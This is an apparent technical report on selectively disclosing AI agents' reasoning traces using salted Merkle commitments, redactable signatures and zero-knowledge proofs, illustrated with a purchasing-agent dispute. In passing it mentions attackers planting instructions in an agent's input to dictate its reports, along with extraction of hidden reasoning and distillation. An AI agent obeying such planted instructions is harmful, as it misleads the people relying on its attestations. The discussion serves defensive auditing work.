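# Selective disclosure of AI agents' reasoning traces with zero-knowledge proofs

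## Agent traces, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. Given a task, it writes out its reasoning, calls outside programs such as search engines or payment systems, reads the results, and repeats these steps until the task is done. The software around the model keeps an ordered record of the run, called a trace. In selective disclosure, the party running the agent (the operator) shows an outsider (the verifier) some entries of the trace, hides the rest, and proves that the hidden entries are consistent with the visible ones and obey a stated rule.

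Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic tool from the 1980s, let someone prove that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it. Working systems exist for the separate parts of a scheme that would use these proofs to selectively disclose agents' reasoning traces, but no published system combines them all.

### What a trace contains

Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, give a formal definition. An agent is a pair: a core, which is the language model, and a set of tools it may call. In round $j$ the core reads everything so far and produces an output $y^{(j)}$ together with some tool calls. The trace is the sequence

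$$\tau = \big((y^{(0)}, T^{(0)}), \dots, (y^{(n)}, T^{(n)})\big),$$

where each $T^{(j)}$ lists the tools called in that round, the input each one got and the result it returned.

*TrajectoryDB* (2026), which describes a database for agent traces, sorts messages into four roles: the system prompt (standing instructions), the user's input, the model's responses, and tool results. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, also logs which model ran, the prompt the model actually received, changes in the agent's environment, and reasoning "when available". For selective disclosure, it is easier to treat each entry, whether an instruction, a stretch of reasoning or a tool result, as a separate step, because the entry is the unit an operator reveals or hides.

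A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can read the model's reasoning, but a company that rents a model often cannot. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, no setting returns the raw reasoning. The customer gets either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, plus an encrypted copy of the reasoning to send back with the next request. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* describes the same practice for the older o3 and o4-mini models, whose users saw only a summary of the reasoning. An operator in this position can commit to the summary or the encrypted copy in its records, but it cannot prove anything about the encrypted wording without the model provider's help.

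### Who wants to see a trace, and why operators hide it

Customers have the clearest claim to see reasoning traces. O’Shei (2026) argues in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that users pay for the reasoning and need it to follow what a long autonomous process did. O’Shei adds that written reasoning isn't always reliable but often gives the first sign of trouble. Auditors may want to see more than customers do. The ten scoring modules of *AgentAudit* use only the trace, so an auditor with a redacted copy could not run them all as designed.

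*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging of events over their lifetime, starting on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 depending on the category. The article does not require showing those logs to outsiders. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that today's logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors record too little for high-risk work, since many serious failures come from unclear delegation and oversight between people and machines. If that argument prevails, traces will contain more information, including more that somebody would like to keep private.

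The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI) is a research centre announced in November 2026 with a £2.4 million grant from the British research agency ARIA. Its motivating example involves two trading partners. A supplier's agent assures a manufacturer's agent that the supplier has low emissions and sound finances, but the records behind those assurances are confidential, so the manufacturer cannot check them. CCTI is still building its planned infrastructure. *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (Yao, Barahimi and Ravi, 2026) describes a related problem in selling data, where the buyer wants to inspect the data before paying but would obtain it by inspecting it.

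Model developers' main stated reason for secrecy is distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models but object when competitors do it to them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three rival laboratories of drawing over 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls written reasoning a prime target. O’Shei reports an OpenAI test on coding and defensive security work in which student models trained on exact traces did better than those trained on high-level summaries. This is some evidence that exact wording matters and that a summary gives away less than a transcript, but it does not show that summaries are harmless.

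That is mainly a worry for whoever trained the model. An operator that only rents a model has other worries, starting with the exposure of private data. Schneier (2026), in *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*, reports on research that recovered 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials from 315,320 blocks of supposedly hidden reasoning. Ordinary logs can leak too. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, recall that the Chinese developer DeepSeek left a database of over a million log entries, including chat histories and access keys, open to anyone. Grigor and colleagues assume a verifier who follows the rules but would take the operator's access keys and proprietary prompts if it saw them. Prompts and reasoning can also reveal a safety policy, such as which signs make the agent treat an invoice as fraudulent, and a reader who knows the signs can avoid them.

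An operator may also hide steps because they look bad. Grigor and colleagues list selective disclosure among the attacks open to a dishonest operator. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes problems with both of the usual remedies. An agent that sends a peer the raw data overshares. If it instead sends only a statement that it has checked and all is well, nobody can verify the statement, and an attacker who has planted instructions in the agent's input can dictate it.

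### The purchasing example

Suppose a company's purchasing agent is buying a machine part. Suppliers A and B submit quotes, A gets the order, and B suspects favouritism. The agent's reasoning trace has eight steps.

| Step | Content | What supplier B gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction: buy the part from whichever supplier quotes less | Revealed |
| 2 | The operator's system prompt | Hidden |
| 3 | Planning | Hidden |
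| 4 | Supplier A's quote: 840 | Hidden |
| 5 | Supplier B's quote: 905 | Revealed |
| 6 | Comparison of the quotes | Hidden |
| 7 | Budget check against a ceiling of 1,000 | Hidden |
| 8 | Order placed with A (no price stated) | Revealed |

Supplier B, the verifier, wants proof that A's quote was lower than its own. The operator is willing to prove this, but A gave its price in confidence, and the operator wants to keep the prompt and the reasoning private.

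### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, 256 bits for the common SHA-256. The same input always gives the same value, and designers aim to ensure that nobody can find two inputs with the same value. If the operator sends B the hash of step 4 on the day of the purchase, it cannot later swap 840 for another figure without B noticing.

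A short value used in this way is called a commitment. It should be binding, so that the operator cannot change the content afterwards, and hiding, so that B cannot read it. A hash of the step alone is binding but not hiding. B can guess how the entry is worded and that the price is a whole number below 905, so it can hash all 904 candidates and look for the match, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second. To prevent this, the operator hashes the step together with a salt, a long random value that B cannot guess. To open the commitment, the operator gives B the step and its salt, and B recomputes the hash.

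With a Merkle tree, the operator can publish one hash for all eight steps instead of eight separate commitments. It hashes the commitments in pairs to get four values, hashes those in pairs to get two, and hashes those two together to get the root, which it publishes. To open step 5, it sends B the text, the salt and three other hashes: the commitment to step 6, the hash covering steps 7 and 8, and the hash covering steps 1 to 4. B uses these to recompute the root and checks that it matches the published one. For a trace of a thousand steps, opening one step takes only ten such hashes.

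### Statement, witness and proof

Opening a commitment reveals a whole step. B wants to know one fact about step 4 but isn't allowed to see the step itself. A zero-knowledge proof can prove that fact to B without revealing the step.

Such a proof starts from a public statement $x$ and a secret witness $w$, the data that makes $x$ true. In an example from Chiesa and colleagues, the statement is that an employee is fit to work at heights, and the witness is the employee's medical records. In the purchasing case, the statement is "step 4 under this root contains a quote from A below 905", and the witness is the text of step 4, its salt and the hashes that link it to the root. The set $R$ contains all pairs $(x,w)$ in which $w$ makes $x$ true. A proof system needs three properties, which Yao and colleagues state in the standard form.

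Completeness means that if $(x,w)$ is in $R$ and both sides follow the protocol, the verifier accepts with probability at least $1-\mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$. The security parameter $\lambda$ is roughly the length of the keys, and $\mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$ shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in $\lambda$.

Soundness: if the statement is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept with more than negligible probability, however it cheats.

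Soundness needs a sharper form when hashes are involved. A hash squeezes long texts into 256 bits, so in principle countless texts share the value that fixes step 4, and some of them surely contain a low quote from A. The bare claim that a suitable text exists would be nearly empty. Practical systems therefore establish that the prover *knows* such a text. Since nobody can find two texts with the same hash, the one the operator knows has to be the one it committed to. (Many of these systems are strictly "arguments", because their soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power. The looser word "proof" is common for both.)

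Zero knowledge is the least obvious of the three. For every efficient verifier $V^*$ there must be an efficient program, the simulator, that receives the statement alone and produces something indistinguishable from what the verifier sees in a real run:

$$\mathrm{View}_{V^*}\big[P(w)\leftrightarrow V^*(x)\big]\approx \mathrm{Sim}(x).$$

The simulator works without the witness, so a simulated proof contains no information about A's price. Any method B could use to extract the price from a real proof would also have to work on a simulated one, so no such method exists.

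Gopalakrishna uses cryptographer Claus Schnorr's identification protocol as the textbook case. In a small example, the arithmetic is modulo 23 and the base is 2, whose powers repeat after 11 steps. The prover's secret is 7, and the public value is $2^7 = 128 \equiv 13$. The statement to be proved is "I know the exponent that turns 2 into 13."

1. The prover picks a random number, say 4, and sends $2^4 = 16$.
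2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, say 3.
3. The prover answers with $4 + 3\cdot 7 = 25 \equiv 3$ (exponents count modulo 11).
4. The verifier checks that $2^3$ equals $16\cdot 13^3$ modulo 23. Both come to 8, so it accepts.

The simulator works backwards, picking the challenge and the answer first, say 5 and 9, and then solving for an opening message that fits, which is 13. The check passes because $2^9$ and $13\cdot 13^5$ both equal 6 modulo 23, and the simulator never used the number 7. Over many runs with random challenges, these transcripts have exactly the same distribution as real ones.

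Anyone can fake a transcript of this proof, but a live exchange is convincing because the prover has to send its opening message before it receives the challenge. Without the secret, it can prepare for only one challenge out of eleven. With groups of realistic size, the chance of guessing right is negligible. In practice, the prover usually computes the challenge itself as a hash of the statement and the opening message, a technique called the Fiat–Shamir transform. This turns the exchange into a single file that anyone can check later.

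Gopalakrishna cites a classical theorem by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson that every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, has a zero-knowledge proof. Any condition that a program can quickly check on the trace itself can therefore be proved in zero knowledge, at least in principle. The practical questions are which condition to choose and how much computation the proof takes, which is a great deal if the condition is that a particular large model wrote the reasoning.

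### What the guarantee is relative to

Both the simulator and the verifier are given the statement being proved, so a zero-knowledge proof does not hide it. Chiesa and colleagues write that the verifier learns nothing "beyond what the claim itself reveals", but a claim can reveal a lot. In the purchasing example, B learns from the statement that A quoted 904 or less. If the operator had chosen to prove that A's quote was lower by exactly 65, B could subtract 65 from its own quote to get 840, and the proof would still be zero-knowledge.

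Text that the operator reveals alongside the proof can also give away hidden text. Step 8 leaves out the price. If the order had repeated it, opening step 8 would have given away step 4, and no cryptography applied to step 4 could have prevented that. Revealed text can also leak hidden text indirectly, because a language model can be trained to write a likely version of the missing reasoning. The proof also doesn't establish where the committed data came from. Gopalakrishna stresses that the proof concerns the committed value, so an operator that wrote a false quote into step 4 can still prove things about the false quote.

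Many available proof systems are succinct, meaning that the proof is short and quick to check even when the computation was long. Succinctness and zero knowledge are separate properties, though people often call all succinct systems "ZK". Grigor and colleagues describe succinct proofs as coming "optionally with zero-knowledge". Dalal, in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, writes that systems like SP1, which is built for small proofs and fast checking, are "not natively zero-knowledge" and offer no privacy guarantees.

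Even a short proof can leak private data. A's price fits into ten bits, and the shortest proofs in use are more than a hundred bytes long. Many hash-based systems convince the verifier by opening randomly chosen positions in an encoded record of the computation. Those positions carry information about the witness unless the designer mixes in random masking values. Dalal describes VEIL, an add-on that gives hash-based systems zero knowledge and increases the prover's work by about 3%.

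Zero knowledge is also easy to get slightly wrong. Dalal's team had the AI model Claude formalise VEIL's main theorems in the proof-checking language Lean, and found that one protocol was only statistically zero-knowledge against an honest verifier (simulated and real transcripts differ by a negligible amount). The paper had claimed perfect zero knowledge (no difference at all). Dalal considers the error harmless in practice. It is more serious if an operator leaves out the zero-knowledge layer altogether, because B's check will still pass.

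## Committing to a trace and opening chosen parts

With a salted Merkle tree, the purchasing company can commit to its whole trace on the day of the order and later show supplier B three of the eight steps. This part of selective disclosure needs no zero-knowledge proof and takes very little computation. Several research systems for logging agents already include some version of it.

### Building the tree

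The operator cuts the trace into steps and stores each one as an exact string of bytes. Exactness matters because re-exporting a log with different line breaks changes every hash. For step $i$, with content $m_i$, the operator draws a random salt $s_i$ and computes a leaf,

$$\ell_i = H(\text{leaf} \parallel s_i \parallel i \parallel m_i),$$

where $\parallel$ joins strings end to end, and the salt and the index $i$ each have a fixed length. It then hashes neighbouring values together, $v = H(\text{node} \parallel v_L \parallel v_R)$, until only the root remains. Apart from the salt, these formulas follow the definition in *PrivaDE* (2025), a protocol for data marketplaces.

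The index ties each text to its place, so the operator can't present step 7 as step 3. The fixed tags "leaf" and "node" prevent the operator from presenting two joined hashes as the content of a step and so "opening" an entry that never existed.

The operator should also publish the number of steps. B can tell from an opening how deep the tree is, but a tree four levels deep can hold nine to sixteen steps. If the order were step 9 of such a trace, the trace could contain a later step cancelling it without B knowing. *MemMark* (2026), a watermarking system for agents' long-term memory, puts the number of entries in a header next to the signed root, along with identifiers for the agent, the user and the session. Its signature covers only the root, so an operator using this design should sign the whole header so that it can't change the count later.

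### Opening steps 1, 5 and 8

To open the three steps, the operator sends B the text and salt of each step, plus four hashes: leaves 2, 6 and 7, and the hash that covers steps 3 and 4. B then rebuilds the root.

1. B hashes step 1, joins the result with leaf 2 and hashes again, then does the same with the value for steps 3 and 4. This gives the value for steps 1 to 4.
2. B hashes step 5 and combines it with leaf 6, then hashes step 8 and combines it with leaf 7.
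3. B combines those two results into the value for steps 5 to 8, combines that with the value for steps 1 to 4, and compares the outcome with the published root.

The four hashes take 128 bytes. If the operator sent a separate path for each step, B would receive nine hashes, or 288 bytes, several of which it could have computed itself. The saving hardly matters at this size, and proofs stay small even for very large logs. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes tamper-evident logs for agents' actions, cites a result by Crosby and Wallach that a proof for a log of 80 million events takes only 3 kilobytes.

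### Why every leaf needs a salt

The opening has given B the leaf hashes of steps 2, 6 and 7, none of which B was supposed to read. Step 6 compares the two quotes, so it probably repeats A's price. Without salts, B could recover that price by guessing the step's wording and trying every candidate price. The hash of step 4 is safer because B receives it only in combination with that of step 3, and would have to guess the planning text too. Salting only step 4, the obviously confidential step, could therefore leave the price exposed through step 6.

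The most developed rules for salts come from SD-JWT, a format for signed digital credentials that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) made a proposed standard in November 2025. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025), which specifies the format, recommends at least 128 random bits per salt. It also requires a new, independent salt for every item, so that seeing some salts doesn't help anyone guess the others.

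Fresh salts also prevent comparisons between traces. Suppose B bids every month and step 2 of each trace is the system prompt. With no salt, or a reused one, leaf 2 changes only when the operator edits the prompt, so B can see when that happens.

Hashing is useful even if the operator never opens anything. *Mandato* (2026), a system that enforces signed limits on what an agent may do, keeps its log readable but replaces sensitive arguments of tool calls with hash commitments. The log then avoids storing personal data in bulk, and it can still support a later disclosure if someone keeps the original text and the salt.

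### Fixing the root in time, and for everyone

If the operator builds the tree only after B complains, it can write whatever trace it likes and open that. The operator therefore has to hand over the root before anyone knows which steps will matter. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) uses this order to catch a hosting company that secretly swaps one model for another. The company publishes the prompt, the answer and the root together, and the verifier chooses which positions to open only after that.

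An outside timestamp gives the root a date that the operator can't change. In *Mandato*, each log record contains the hash of the previous one, and at intervals the system computes a Merkle root over a batch of records and has it timestamped under the RFC 3161 standard. The design's target version uses "qualified" timestamps, which are presumed intact under the EU's eIDAS regulation. The hash chain alone offers little protection, because an operator with the whole log can rewrite one record and recompute everything after it. But the operator can't rewrite anything before the last stamped checkpoint. Frequent checkpoints during a run are therefore better than one at the end, which leaves the operator time to edit the reasoning before it is stamped.

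A date doesn't stop the operator from giving different suppliers different roots for the same session. Suppose a third supplier, C, also lost the order. The operator could commit to one trace in which A quoted 840 and another in which A quoted 700, give B the first root and C the second, and pass both suppliers' checks. If the operator signs the roots, B and C can detect this by comparing them, since two different signed roots for the same session are evidence of cheating.

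*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) stores only the root on a blockchain, so that everyone reads it from the same place, and keeps the logs elsewhere. *Right to History* instead borrows from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record the certificates websites use to identify themselves. Entries can only be added to such a log, and its keeper can produce a consistency proof, a short list of hashes showing that today's tree contains yesterday's entries unchanged, with new ones added only at the end. A verifier that keeps old roots can therefore detect rewriting, but to detect two parallel versions, verifiers must compare roots or fetch them from a common source. None of this stops an operator from running the agent many times and publishing the root of the run it prefers.

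### How finely to cut the trace

The unit of disclosure could be a token (the word fragment that language models read and write), a sentence or a whole step. For a trace of 20,000 tokens, about 80 kilobytes of text, the costs with 16-byte salts look like this:

| Unit | Leaves | Salts to store | Hashes to open one unit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 20,000 | 320 KB | 15 (480 bytes) |
| Sentence of 20 tokens | 1,000 | 16 KB | 10 (320 bytes) |
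| Step of 500 tokens | 40 | 640 bytes | 6 (192 bytes) |

All of these figures are well within a modern server's capacity, and the operator can reduce the storage by deriving all the salts from one secret key. The bigger problem is that hiding part of a trace can change the meaning of what remains. An operator that can hide single tokens can hide the "not" in "supplier B is not reliable". Hiding whole sentences is safer, but "A is the better choice" can still mislead if the hidden sentence after it begins with "However". Hiding whole steps keeps the context within each step, but forces the operator to hide a long passage because it contains one price.

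The units can also be nested. In SD-JWT, as Fett and colleagues explain, the issuer of a credential can treat an address as one block or make the street, town, region and country separately disclosable. The issuer can also hide the existence of a list and of each entry in it. The same approach would suit a trace. Tool results usually have named fields, so the operator can give A's price its own leaf, while keeping reasoning in whole steps or at least whole paragraphs. The operator has to decide this before it publishes the root, because afterwards it needs a zero-knowledge proof to show only part of a leaf.

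### Redactable signatures, SD-JWT and BBS

Cryptographers worked on revealing parts of an authenticated document long before anyone wanted to do so with agent traces. With a redactable signature, the author signs a document once, and someone else can later delete parts without the author's key while the signature on the remainder still verifies. Samelin (2012) attributes the term to Johnson and colleagues in 2002, and credits Steinfeld and Bull with introducing the same concept that year as "content extraction signatures".

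Redactable signatures involve three parties. For example, a hospital signs a medical record, a database removes what a particular reader shouldn't see, and the reader trusts the rest because they trust the hospital. With an agent trace, the operator usually writes, signs and redacts the record. The mathematics is the same, but the signature then authenticates only the operator's own account of events.

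The older schemes differ in how much they reveal about what is missing. *Redactable Signatures for Tree-Structured Data* (Brzuska, Busch and colleagues) defines two levels of protection. A scheme has *privacy* if nobody can learn anything about the content of the deleted parts. In the formal test, an adversary chooses two documents that become identical after one deletion each, receives the redacted version of one of them, and must tell which document it came from. A scheme has *transparency* if nobody can tell whether a deletion took place. Transparency implies privacy, but the reverse doesn't hold. In the paper's medical example, a blank where an HIV test would appear reveals that the patient took the test, even though the result stays secret.

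A Merkle tree with numbered leaves offers privacy without transparency. In *Efficient Transparent Redactable Signatures with a Single Signature Invocation*, Haber, Horne and Zhang (2016) achieve transparency with similar components by shuffling the salted commitments and mixing in dummy values that look exactly like real ones. Shuffling destroys the order of the document, so they separately encode which part precedes which. Their simpler scheme does this for every pair of parts, so its size grows with the square of the number of parts. The expected overhead of their more efficient scheme grows only in proportion to the number of parts.

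SD-JWT hides some of the structure of the signed data, but not all of it. Its signed payload contains a salted hash in place of each hideable item, and the issuer may add decoy hashes to obscure how many items there are. Named fields appear in shuffled order, but list entries keep their positions. Because a trace is a list, an operator using SD-JWT without modification would show B exactly where the withheld entries are.

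With BBS signatures, the signer signs a list of messages once, and the holder then produces a zero-knowledge proof that it has a valid signature on a list containing the messages it shows. Each proof is freshly randomised. *The BBS Signature Scheme* (Looker, 2025) states that verifiers cannot link two proofs to each other, even if they collude with the signer. SD-JWT prevents verifiers from linking presentations only if the issuer provides a batch of separately salted credentials, and an issuer colluding with a verifier can still link them. A BBS proof reveals how many messages the signer signed and the positions of the ones the holder shows, so Looker recommends padding all lists to a common length. A large quantum computer could forge BBS signatures but could not uncover the hidden messages in old proofs. The IRTF, the IETF's sister body for research, still listed BBS as a draft, whose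 tenth revision was valid until July 2026.

The two formats also differ in who decides what may be hidden. IOTA's *Zero Knowledge Selective Disclosure (ZK-SD-VCs)* explains that the issuer decides with SD-JWT, while the holder of a BBS-type credential can conceal any field. This makes little difference for a trace, because the operator is normally both the issuer and the holder.

Microsoft's *Vega* goes further and reveals no part of the document. The holder of an ordinary digital driving licence can prove a fact from it, such as that they are over 21, without the issuer changing anything. For a licence of about 2 kilobytes, the proof takes 92 milliseconds to make and is 108 kilobytes long. The method also hides the licence's length.

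| Technique | Number of hidden parts | Position of hidden parts |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle tree with numbered, salted leaves | Roughly visible, exact if the operator publishes the count | Visible |
| Tree signatures of Brzuska and colleagues | Hidden | Hidden |
| Shuffled commitments of Haber and colleagues | Hidden, within a stated uncertainty | Hidden |
| SD-JWT | Upper limit visible | Hidden for named fields, visible for list entries |
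| BBS | Visible unless the signer pads the list | Visible |
| Vega | Hidden | Hidden |

Visible gaps seem the better default for agent traces, with padding where a trace's length is sensitive. If the operator could delete steps invisibly, B might mistake three disclosed steps for the whole trace and never ask about the rest. Brzuska and colleagues accept plain privacy where the reader already expects redactions, as B does. *Accountable Redactable Signatures* (Pöhls and Samelin, 2015) describes a construction that offers either transparency or public accountability, depending on its building blocks, and associates accountability with legal requirements.

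### Letting the verifier choose

So far the operator has picked the steps to open. A verifier who suspects that the hidden remainder contains invented entries can instead demand steps at random. If a fraction $f$ of a long trace is fabricated, and the verifier recognises a fabricated step when it sees one, then $k$ random openings find at least one with probability

$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

If 10% of the entries are fabricated, opening 22 at random catches at least one fabricated entry about 90% of the time, and opening 44 does so 99% of the time. If only 1% are fabricated, it takes about 230 openings to reach 90%. Random checks therefore work well against widespread padding but often miss a single false entry, which may be the only one that matters in a dispute like B's.

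Every opening also reveals text. If four steps of the 40-step trace in the table above are fabricated, the verifier must open 17 steps for a 90% chance of finding at least one of the four, which means reading over two fifths of the trace. The formula gives a few more openings because it allows the same step to be drawn twice.

The verifier has to choose the positions after it receives the root. If the operator skips this exchange and computes the positions from a hash of the root, as in the Fiat–Shamir transform, it can change one salt, get a new root and new positions, and repeat until the positions miss every fabricated step. With 22 openings, this takes about ten attempts. To make the search infeasible, at around $2^{80}$ attempts, the operator would have to open more than 500 steps.

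*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) applies the same pattern to a model's internal calculations, committing to all of them and opening only the positions that a test checks. A verifier can recompute these values because they are numbers, but recomputation can't show whether a paragraph of reasoning is genuine. The formula depends on the unstated assumption that the verifier can tell.

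### CoIn: spot checks on hidden reasoning

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang et al., 2025) is the closest existing system to a spot check on hidden reasoning, and its concern is billing. Model providers charge for reasoning tokens that customers never see, and these often outnumber the answer tokens by more than ten to one. One run of OpenAI's o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. A provider could overstate the count or pad the reasoning with cheap filler, and the customer could not tell.

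CoIn adds a trusted auditor, who chooses an embedding model. This model turns text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The provider divides the hidden reasoning into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens. It then makes a fingerprint for each token by joining the embedding of the whole block to the embedding of the token alone. The provider hashes the fingerprints into a Merkle tree and gives the auditor the root.

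When a customer requests an audit, it starts with 30% of the blocks and a random 10% of the tokens in each. The provider sends those tokens' fingerprints with their sibling hashes, and the auditor recomputes the root. This catches a provider that only overstated its token count, because it has no leaves for the missing tokens. To catch filler, two small neural networks score whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block fits the final answer. If the scores are too low, the audit moves to another block, and it flags the provider only if no blocks remain and none has passed.

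Sun and colleagues tested five kinds of padding on reasoning from the open model DeepSeek-R1, from random words to passages retrieved for their similarity to the real text. With three fabricated tokens for every genuine one, the better version of the audit detected up to 94.7% of cases on average. Detection was lower, at about 84%, when the fabricated tokens were copied from the same prompt, reasoning or answer. It fell to 40.1% when only 10% of the tokens were fabricated.

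That last figure is far below what the formula predicts. An average trace in the tests had about 17 blocks of 256 tokens, so even the first round samples roughly 125 tokens. If the forged tokens were evenly spread and the auditor could recognise each one, it would catch the provider more than 99.99% of the time. The auditor has enough samples but can't judge them well enough. A cheating provider also gets several chances, because passing any round ends the audit.

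Genuine reasoning often looks like filler, too. The network that compares blocks with answers wrongly rejected about 12% of honest blocks. When a large language model was given the text of samples this network had misjudged, it also failed to recognise 36.7% of the real blocks as reasoning towards the answer. Sun and colleagues suggest that some real reasoning has little to do with the answer. Such mistakes can harm an honest provider, because a provider that fails the whole audit may have to show the customer its original reasoning.

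Even a successful audit reveals some information about the hidden blocks. With 256-token blocks, audits of honest providers exposed the embeddings of 38% of blocks and under 4% of individual tokens. Larger blocks reduced the number of rounds but increased the share of blocks exposed, to 49% at 1,024 tokens. To test what a dishonest auditor could learn from this, Sun and colleagues had a language model reconstruct hidden blocks from 100 mathematics problems, using the question, the answer, the exposed tokens and Wikipedia articles retrieved with the block embeddings. The reconstructions shared little wording with the originals (a BLEU score of 0.03 to 0.05, where 1 is identical) but scored 0.83 or 0.84 on BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning.

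Sun and colleagues conclude that reconstructed traces keep the core meaning of the originals but not their wording. That may overstate the leak, because BERTScore tends to be high even for loosely related texts, and they report no reconstruction from the question and answer alone for comparison. The result is somewhat reassuring for a provider worried about distillation, since student models learn more from exact traces, but not for an operator hiding a supplier's price, because the price is part of the meaning.

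CoIn's leaves also have no salts, which allows an attack that the reconstruction test didn't cover. Opening one token gives the auditor the block embedding, which every token in the block shares, and the leaf hash of the neighbouring token. The auditor can then identify the neighbour by computing the fingerprint of each of the tokenizer's roughly 130,000 entries until one matches. The next hash in the path covers two more tokens, so there are about 17 billion combinations, which a graphics card can try in seconds or minutes. This works only if the auditor can reproduce the provider's embeddings bit for bit, but if it can, opening 10% of a block exposes about a third of it. A random salt in each leaf would prevent the attack and would add 16 bytes per token.

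### What an opening establishes

A valid opening shows that a certain text was at a certain place in the record when the operator published the root, but not how the text got there. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* acknowledges that its own commitments do not prove that the opened values came from running the model on the given prompt. For evidence that they did, it relies on statistical and economic arguments or on trusted hardware.

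When B opens step 5, it can compare the quote of 905 recorded there with the one it sent. It can't check A's quote in step 4 this way, even if the operator opens that step too.

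## Proving properties of the hidden steps

Supplier B can check the three steps that the operator opened, but its complaint is about step 4, which the operator won't open. The operator therefore has to prove something about the text of step 4 without revealing it.

### The statement

The public part consists of the root $C$, the number of steps $n$, the revealed steps $R$ (pairs of a position $i$ and a text $r_i$) and a predicate $P$, which is a yes-or-no condition on the trace. The operator proves that it knows texts $m_1,\dots,m_n$ and salts $s_1,\dots,s_n$ such that

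$$\mathrm{Root}(\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n)=C,\qquad m_i=r_i \ \text{ for all } (i,r_i)\in R,\qquad P(m_1,\dots,m_n)=1,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the salted leaf hash of step $i$.

$P$ can take both hidden and revealed steps as input. For example, it could require that the supplier named in step 8 is the one with the lower quote in steps 4 and 5, which would show that the hidden quote is consistent with the visible order. When $P$ depends on only a few steps, the operator can leave the rest out of the proof. To prove a claim about step 4 alone, the operator needs only that step, its salt and the three hashes that link it to the root.

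Each of the measured systems described below proves only a part of this statement.

### Turning the statement into a circuit

Most proof systems require a program to be rewritten as an arithmetic circuit, a fixed list of equations over whole numbers modulo a large prime $p$. In a common format, each equation (a constraint) contains one multiplication, and the number of constraints largely determines how long the proof takes to make.

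A circuit has no loops of variable length, so its designer has to set a maximum input length in advance, and shorter inputs are padded to fit. *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (Jing and Qi, 2025), for example, allows 64 bytes per message and adds constraints that force every byte after the end of the message to be zero. Without those constraints, a prover could put extra characters in the padding.

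The circuit also has to recompute hashes to tie the predicate to the committed trace. *ServeGuard* (2026) uses this method to certify small add-on modules for language models. Its circuit hashes the secret module together with a salt and outputs the hash publicly, so a single check verifies both the claim and that it is about the committed module.

Hashing often requires more constraints than any other part of the proof. SHA-256 shuffles and combines individual bits, which a processor does quickly, but a circuit has to treat every bit as a separate number. Standard circuits need roughly 27,000 constraints for each 64-byte block. Cryptographers have therefore designed hash functions built from multiplications and additions, which circuits handle well. The best known is Poseidon, which Grassi and colleagues published in 2021. A typical version hashes two numbers, each holding up to 31 bytes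 of text. It computes 81 fifth powers, each of which takes three multiplications, for a total of 243 constraints.

Hashing the 80-kilobyte trace from the previous section would take about 34 million constraints with SHA-256 and about 310,000 with Poseidon. A laptop that proves 100,000 constraints per second would need almost six minutes with SHA-256 and three seconds with Poseidon, if it had enough memory. That speed is close to what Zhou (2026) measured on an Apple M2 in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*. Hashing only step 4, which has 200 bytes of text, would take about 270,000 constraints with SHA-256 and 2,000 with Poseidon. SHA-256 is therefore practical for a claim about one step but slow for claims about a long trace.

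Poseidon's drawback is that cryptographers have had two decades less to look for weaknesses in it than in SHA-256. The operator must also choose the hash function before it publishes the root. If it used SHA-256 during the run and later wants to switch to Poseidon for proofs that need less computation, it must first prove that both trees contain the same text.

### Proving that A's quote is below 905

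Suppose the operator stored A's price as a separate field containing the number $v = 840$. Prices are whole numbers, so "below 905" means that $d = 904 - v$ is not negative. Arithmetic modulo $p$ has no negative numbers, so the circuit tests the size of $d$ instead:

1. The operator supplies ten secret values $b_0,\dots,b_9$, the binary digits of $d$. Here $d = 64$, so $b_6$ is 1 and the others are 0.
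2. The circuit checks that each one is 0 or 1, using the constraint $b_i(1-b_i)=0$.
3. The circuit checks that $b_0 + 2b_1 + 4b_2 + \dots + 512b_9 = d$.

If A had quoted 950, $d$ would be $-46$, which modulo $p$ is the large number $p-46$. Ten binary digits can represent numbers only up to 1,023, so no choice of digits would satisfy the circuit. A similar check on $v$ rules out a negative price. The two checks take 22 constraints, about one per cent of the number used for the Poseidon hashing that links the price to the root.

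The constraints in the second line are easy to forget, but the proof is worthless without them. If they were missing, an operator with a quote of 950 could set $b_0$ to $-46$ and the other digits to 0, and the sum would still be correct. An honest operator would never notice the omission, because its own proofs would still verify.

If the price is part of a sentence, the circuit also has to find it and convert the characters into a number. It must check that the digits follow the word "price" and that no other digit comes after them. Otherwise, the operator could use only the first three digits of a quote of 8,400 and claim the price was 840.

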